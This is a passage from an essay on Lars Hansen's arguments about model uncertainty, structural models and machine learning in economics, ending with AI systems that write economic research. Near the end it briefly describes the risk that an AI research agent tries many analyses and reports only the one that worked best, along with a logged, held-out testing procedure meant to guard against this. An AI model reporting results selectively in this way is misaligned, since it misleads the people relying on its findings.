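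All these remarks are about economists, politicians and the press, and Hansen does not apply them to algorithms. When the panel's host asked whether machine learning might weaken the influence of ideology or reproduce it, he gave the reply about short-term forecasting and did not mention overconfidence. He comes closest to applying the warning to machine learning in his chapter with Sargent, where they complain of "data rich" hype and point out that data can only help us estimate the parameters of models that somebody has proposed. Extending the warning to machine learning is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because a politician who wants certainty can quote a computer's forecast as easily as an economist's, and may find it harder to question.

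### Overconfidence in structural models

Hansen himself says that structural models are open to the same charge. He writes in the essay that, before the financial crisis of 2008–09, the models in central banks' research departments usually gave the financial sector a passive role. Economists treated financial markets as barometers of the economy and seldom as a cause of major trouble, and many thought that crises were largely a thing of the past in countries like the United States. He concludes that economists can broadly agree on a model and still be wrong. He is also sceptical of people who say they saw the crisis coming, and asks whether they predicted its size and how many other crises they predicted that never came.

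In Hansen's terms this was misspecification, and comparing several central banks' models would not have revealed it if they all left out the same thing. His rule would have given only partial protection, because the imaginary opponent can change the probabilities of outcomes that the model allows but cannot add new outcomes. If policy A could also lose 100, and the model gave that loss zero probability, no value of $\theta$ would make the rule account for it. A central bank that applied the rule to a model without bank failures might have prepared for a deeper recession, but the model would have given it no reason to look at the banks.

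Even when a structural model has the right form, its estimates may be too imprecise to support a confident recommendation. In *Structural models for policy-making*, Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues (2022) measured this imprecision in a well-known model by Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin. The model has 88 parameters and describes how young American men choose between school, different kinds of work, the military and staying at home. Using the original data on 1,373 men, their best estimate was that a $2,000 college tuition subsidy would add an average of 0.65 years of schooling. They then drew 30,000 sets of parameter values, kept those they could not reject at the 90% level, and repeated the prediction with each. The predictions ranged from 0.15 to 1.10 years.

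The uncertainty also changed which policy looked best. The model sorts the men into four types by their abilities at 16, and a government might offer the subsidy to only one type. Based on the best estimates, it should choose Type 2, who would gain 0.81 years. Type 1 would gain least, because most of them finish college anyway. But a government that judged each option by its worst case would choose Type 1, whose gain is at least 0.18 years, compared with 0.17 for Type 2 and zero for Types 3 and 4. Improving the worst case by 0.01 years is a poor reason to give up a much larger expected gain. Hansen and Sargent's penalty is meant to avoid such extremes, because it increases as the opponent moves away from the best estimate.

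Economists seldom report ranges like these. In a 2011 handbook chapter, Keane and others said they knew of no applied work that showed how uncertain parameters affect a structural model's policy predictions. Eisenhauer and colleagues believed this was still true in 2022. Their own range is probably too narrow, because they assume that the model is right and only its parameter values are uncertain. The range therefore covers some of what Hansen calls ambiguity but doesn't account for misspecification.

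Even a very flexible machine-learning method cannot recover the true relationship between variables exactly from a finite sample, so it forecasts less accurately than someone who knew that relationship would. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (December 2025) derives a minimum size for this gap and finds that it is large for financial data such as stock returns, bond yields and credit spreads. Standard machine-learning tests can therefore substantially understate how predictable markets are. An analyst whose algorithm fails to forecast stock returns may conclude that they are unpredictable, when the sample was just too small for the algorithm to learn the pattern.

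## Machine learning inside economic models, and AI that does economic research

Some economists, including Hansen, combine structural models with machine learning by using neural networks to work out what their own models imply. In *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty*, a preliminary draft, Barnett, Brock, Hansen and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to solve a climate model too large for the older methods.

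### How a neural network solves a model

In the draft, a planner for the world economy divides output between consumption and investment in dirty capital, green capital and research. Green capital emits no carbon, unlike dirty capital, but is less productive at first. Research raises the chance of a breakthrough that would make green capital more productive. The best decision depends on four numbers: the total stock of capital, the green share of it, the temperature and the stock of knowledge.

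Older methods lay a grid over all possible situations and calculate a value at each point. If three numbers describe each situation and each number has 100 steps, the grid has a million points. Four numbers give 100 million points, and ten give a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Economists call this the curse of dimensionality. According to the draft, standard grid methods almost never produce a solution with four or more numbers.

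A neural network replaces the grid with one flexible formula that takes in the four numbers and returns a value. Leaving aside the planner's doubts about the model, the right formula satisfies this equation in every situation:

$$\delta V(x)=\max_{\alpha}\left\{f(x,\alpha)+\mathcal{L}^{\alpha}V(x)\right\}$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $\alpha$ is the planner's decisions, and $V(x)$ is how good the situation is, now and in the future. The equation is like the formula for the return on a share. At the team's discount rate $\delta$ of 2.5%, a situation worth 100 should yield 2.5 a year. That yield is what people enjoy now, $f$, which is like a dividend, plus the expected change in value, $\mathcal{L}^{\alpha}V$, which is like a rise in the share price. The "max" means the planner makes the best decisions available.

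Nobody knows $V$ or the best decisions at the start, so the team uses one network for each and trains them in turn:

1. Both networks start with a guess.
2. The program holds the decisions fixed, measures the gap between the two sides of the equation in many situations, and adjusts the value network to shrink the squared gap.
3. It then holds the value network fixed and adjusts the decision network to make the right-hand side as large as possible.
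4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the gap is close to zero.

The team works backwards, first solving the model for a world in which the breakthrough has happened and the planner knows how harmful warming is. They use that solution to solve it for the worlds where only one of these is true, and then use those solutions for today's world, where neither is. Because the planner distrusts the model, the program also has to find the probabilities that Hansen's imaginary opponent would choose.

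The networks train on the equation, not on economic records, and the economists supply every term in it. They decided that green capital starts out about a sixth less productive than dirty capital, that a breakthrough might leave its productivity unchanged, raise it by half or double it, and that the expected wait for one is between 30 and 80 years. They also supplied the climate models, the damage curves and the penalty on the opponent. Some of these choices rest on data, such as World Bank figures for output. Economic logic implies that worse damage should mean a lower value, but existing neural-network methods did not reliably produce this result, so the team made the severity of the damage an extra input.

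The planner in this draft initially spends between 2.5% and 3.5% of output on research, and spends more when it distrusts the model. In the 2026 climate paper, a planner with no doubts spends only 0.63%. The two models make different assumptions about what research can achieve and how the economy works, and we cannot learn which is closer to the truth by using a better solver.

The solutions may also be inaccurate. Barnett and colleagues compared their solution with a grid solution for the world after both events, which takes only three numbers to describe, and the two agreed. No grid solution exists for today's world, which is the one that matters for policy, so the team relied on the size of the remaining error and on a comparison with another neural-network method, which was still preliminary.

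This kind of work has grown quickly. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, teaches four families of methods to doctoral students and central bank researchers, and one of them can handle up to 500 continuous variables. They share the idea that "economic structure drives the learning problem". Some methods put the structure in the equation used to train the network, as in the climate draft. In others, economists solve a slow structural model a limited number of times and fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate, to the results. They can then try thousands of parameter values or policies without solving the original model again. Reporting ranges like the one for the college tuition subsidy therefore takes less computation, but any mistakes in the original model carry over to the surrogate.

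### Do people in the models know too much?

A faster solver is of little use if the people in the model behave in ways that no real person could. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, criticizes models in which households differ in income and wealth on these grounds. Suppose someone in such a model is considering a mortgage and wants to forecast interest rates. Those rates depend on how much everyone saves, which depends on how much everyone owns, so under rational expectations the borrower forecasts the wealth of the whole population to forecast a single price. Mathematicians call the resulting equation the Master equation, and economists have nicknamed it the "Monster equation".

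Moll argues that if the best computers struggle with this equation, it is implausible that households solve it. He thinks macroeconomists are spending too much effort and computing power on an unrealistically complex problem. The difficulty also keeps economists from applying these models to some of the biggest questions, including why rich countries have occasional financial crises. That is one of Hansen's main examples of a question that needs a model.

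Moll wants to keep structure in economic models. In the models he prefers, people still pursue their goals as well as they can and prices still balance supply and demand, but people forecast prices directly. He sets three tests for any account of how they forecast. Economists must be able to compute it, it must fit the evidence on what people expect, and it must have some immunity to the Lucas critique. A model that copied people's expectations from last year's survey would fail the last test, because the expectations in the model would stay the same when policy changed.

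Hansen's co-author Sargent defended rational expectations at a discussion with students in June 2026, though not in reply to Moll. According to Peking University HSBC Business School's *Thomas Sargent on Rational Expectations, AI, and the Future of Learning* (2026), he said that it is an assumption about people inside a model and was never meant to describe how real people think. Its main advantage is simplicity, because the modeller does not have to choose numbers to describe anyone's beliefs. His defence is a fair answer to the charge that the assumption is unrealistic, but it is less convincing for the models Moll has in mind, which the assumption makes harder to compute.

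Moll and others have since tried an alternative based on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trying them out many times. In *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), households know their own budgets and how their incomes vary, but not how the economy sets prices. The program gives them a rule for saving that depends on current prices, simulates the whole economy under many random shocks, and averages how well off the households are over their lives. It then adjusts the rule to make them better off and runs the simulation again. The method solved one model in about 75 seconds. Several research teams had tried to solve that model for an earlier comparison of methods, and none succeeded.

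If the government in the simulation changes its policy, households can learn the new prices by the same process. Yang and colleagues therefore believe that the method passes Moll's tests on computing and the Lucas critique, but they do not claim that it describes how people really learn. Households may also form wrong beliefs about events they rarely see. This could weaken models of financial crises, which the team considers a promising use of the method, although real investors probably make the same mistake.

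### Finding what a theory leaves out

Machine learning can also help economists to write better theories. Liang begins with a way to measure how much a theory misses:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{error of a naive guess}-\text{error of the theory}}{\text{error of a naive guess}-\text{lowest achievable error}}$$

A theory that predicts no better than the naive guess scores 0%, and one that predicts as well as possible scores 100%. Nobody knows the lowest achievable error in most data sets, so economists often use the error of a flexible machine-learning method instead.

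One of her examples is Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022), a study of people who played the same game repeatedly. A leading theory of how players learn was only about 30% complete. The researchers looked at which variables the machine-learning methods relied on most, and realised that players were sorting their possible moves into two groups and tended to avoid a group they had recently chosen from. When the researchers added this habit to the theory, it predicted as well as the best algorithm, and people could still understand it.

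Other researchers deliberately look for cases where a theory fails. Fudenberg and Liang (2019) took a simple theory that predicted play in existing laboratory games very well and trained an algorithm to predict where the theory would fail. They used the algorithm to choose new games and asked people to play them, and the theory predicted their play badly. In Hansen's terms, they had found a misspecification before it could mislead anyone. Economists who study financial crises can seldom run such tests.

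In these studies the algorithm pointed researchers to a pattern, but a person still had to work out what it meant. Liang asks whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could take over that step. She describes a study by Han (2025) in which language models suggested ways to measure how schooling affects earnings. To measure this, economists look for something that changes how long people stay in school but affects their pay in no other way. The models produced standard answers, such as the distance to the nearest college, which they may have reproduced from their training data. They also produced new ones, including crime rates on campus and the amount of student housing. Experts rated the new ideas as only slightly less valid than the standard ones.

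### AI as a researcher

By the autumn of 2026, language models were doing whole research projects. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the analyses in published articles, using the data and code posted with them. Across 4,452 articles from five journals, it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy need not be an important error. In 496 articles it made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. It also developed extensions of 923 articles that fit their original goals and assumptions. Schwartz did the work as a contractor for the AI company Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.

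The extensions kept the original economists' assumptions, but other systems start with much less. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who was Barack Obama's top economic adviser, built one that takes a topic, often a single line, and returns a finished paper. Anthropic's model Claude chooses the question, gathers data, runs the analysis and responds to simulated referees. One of the papers Furman has posted in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* examines 182 American counties where a first data centre opened. It finds no detectable change in household electricity prices over the next six years, then sets out a small model of how utilities share out their costs. In that model, a new data centre helps to pay the fixed costs of the grid, so other customers' prices should rise only if the data centre pays too little or the utility's own costs grow. This is much simpler than a structural model of a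 whole economy, but Claude used it to explain the pattern it found in the data.

Furman told the news site Axios that AI systems, when used properly, are factually more reliable "than any human" (Irwin 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*). If he ran the Council of Economic Advisers at the White House now, he said, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose AI over 20 staff members who had or were working towards doctorates. He still finds AI less creative than the best people.

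Furman's confidence is hard to reconcile with another check. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* that two researchers ran an AI verifier on 1,000 papers by AI agents and found at least one severe error in 842, including errors that invalidated the main result. A separate review of 100 papers accepted by top journals found a grave error in one in ten, although the two exercises are not directly comparable. The discrepancy may be partly because Furman was talking about facts and about systems with agents that check them, whereas a paper can copy every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Furman also warns that nobody has verified the papers on his site.

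Automated research also makes it easier to be overconfident, because an agent can try a thousand ways of analysing the same data and report only the one that worked best. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper published by the Philadelphia Fed, agents searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts, and their results beat the benchmarks of an earlier study. To guard against lucky finds, the procedure logs the search and tests the results on data the agents had not used.

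Sargent is more cautious than Furman. In December 2026 he called AI "a very good co-author or graduate student" for precisely defined tasks, according to *Nobel Economist Sargent Says AI Cannot Replace Human Judgment*, an EconoTimes article reporting a release from the Peking University business school. But he said economists must check its work closely, and that he would not ask it to use a method he did not understand himself. He thinks AI progresses quickly in mathematics because mathematicians agree on the rules, whereas economists apply mathematics to a world where people change their behaviour.

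Three months earlier, Sargent had compared today's AI to Johannes Kepler, who found the patterns in how planets move before Isaac Newton explained them. *Nobel Laureate Sargent: AI Is Still in Its "Kepler Stage"* (Beijing News, 2026) also reports his view that every neural network contains a model, with assumptions about the world, and can fail when conditions change. Hansen makes a similar argument, but Sargent applies it directly to modern AI.

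Sargent and Furman agree that AI is good at routine work but differ mainly on how much of economics is routine. Furman's system works from a one-line topic rather than a precisely defined task, so it already goes beyond the role that Sargent describes. How well it does there is less certain. *The Economist* cites a comparison in which AI-written papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas and much less in their execution.

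### If AI builds the model

Suppose the council that wants free buses asks an AI system for advice. The system writes a structural model of how commuters choose, fits it to the ticket records and predicts 24% more passengers. This is consistent with Hansen's claim that comparing policies takes a model, because the system used one. It would refute the claim that a human has to supply the model, but Hansen may never have said that. His 2018 essay does not specify who must build the framework. His later remarks stress the modeller's judgement, but he was describing questions the data leave open, which an AI system would also have to settle.

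The council would find it harder to know what to do if the system gave only the answer "24%". If Sargent is right, the number still depends on assumptions, but the council cannot see them. Hansen's rule for robust decisions would not help, because its imaginary opponent can only alter a stated set of probabilities. The council could ask the system to explain the number, but the explanation might have little to do with how the system reached it. So Hansen's case for a model that people can inspect is stronger than any case for a human author.

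AI also produces more models without adding much evidence about events that have not happened. A system might write fifty bus models in an afternoon, all of which fit the old records. The council would then face more ambiguity than it did with two analysts. The fifty models might also share an omission, much as central banks' models did before 2008, if the system took its ideas from the same published research. But a system told to look for problems might point out that crowded buses run more slowly, which neither analyst had considered.

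Someone would still have to decide how cautious to be. Hansen and his co-authors hold that researchers should not make that choice for society. If they are right, an AI system should not make it either, however good its models are.

Past policy changes are a poor test of such a system, because its training data may include accounts of what happened next. *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025) warns that this kind of leakage from training data can spoil economists' estimates. A fairer test would be to record forecasts from the system and from human analysts before a new policy begins. A city could try this with a change in bus fares and have an answer within a year or two.
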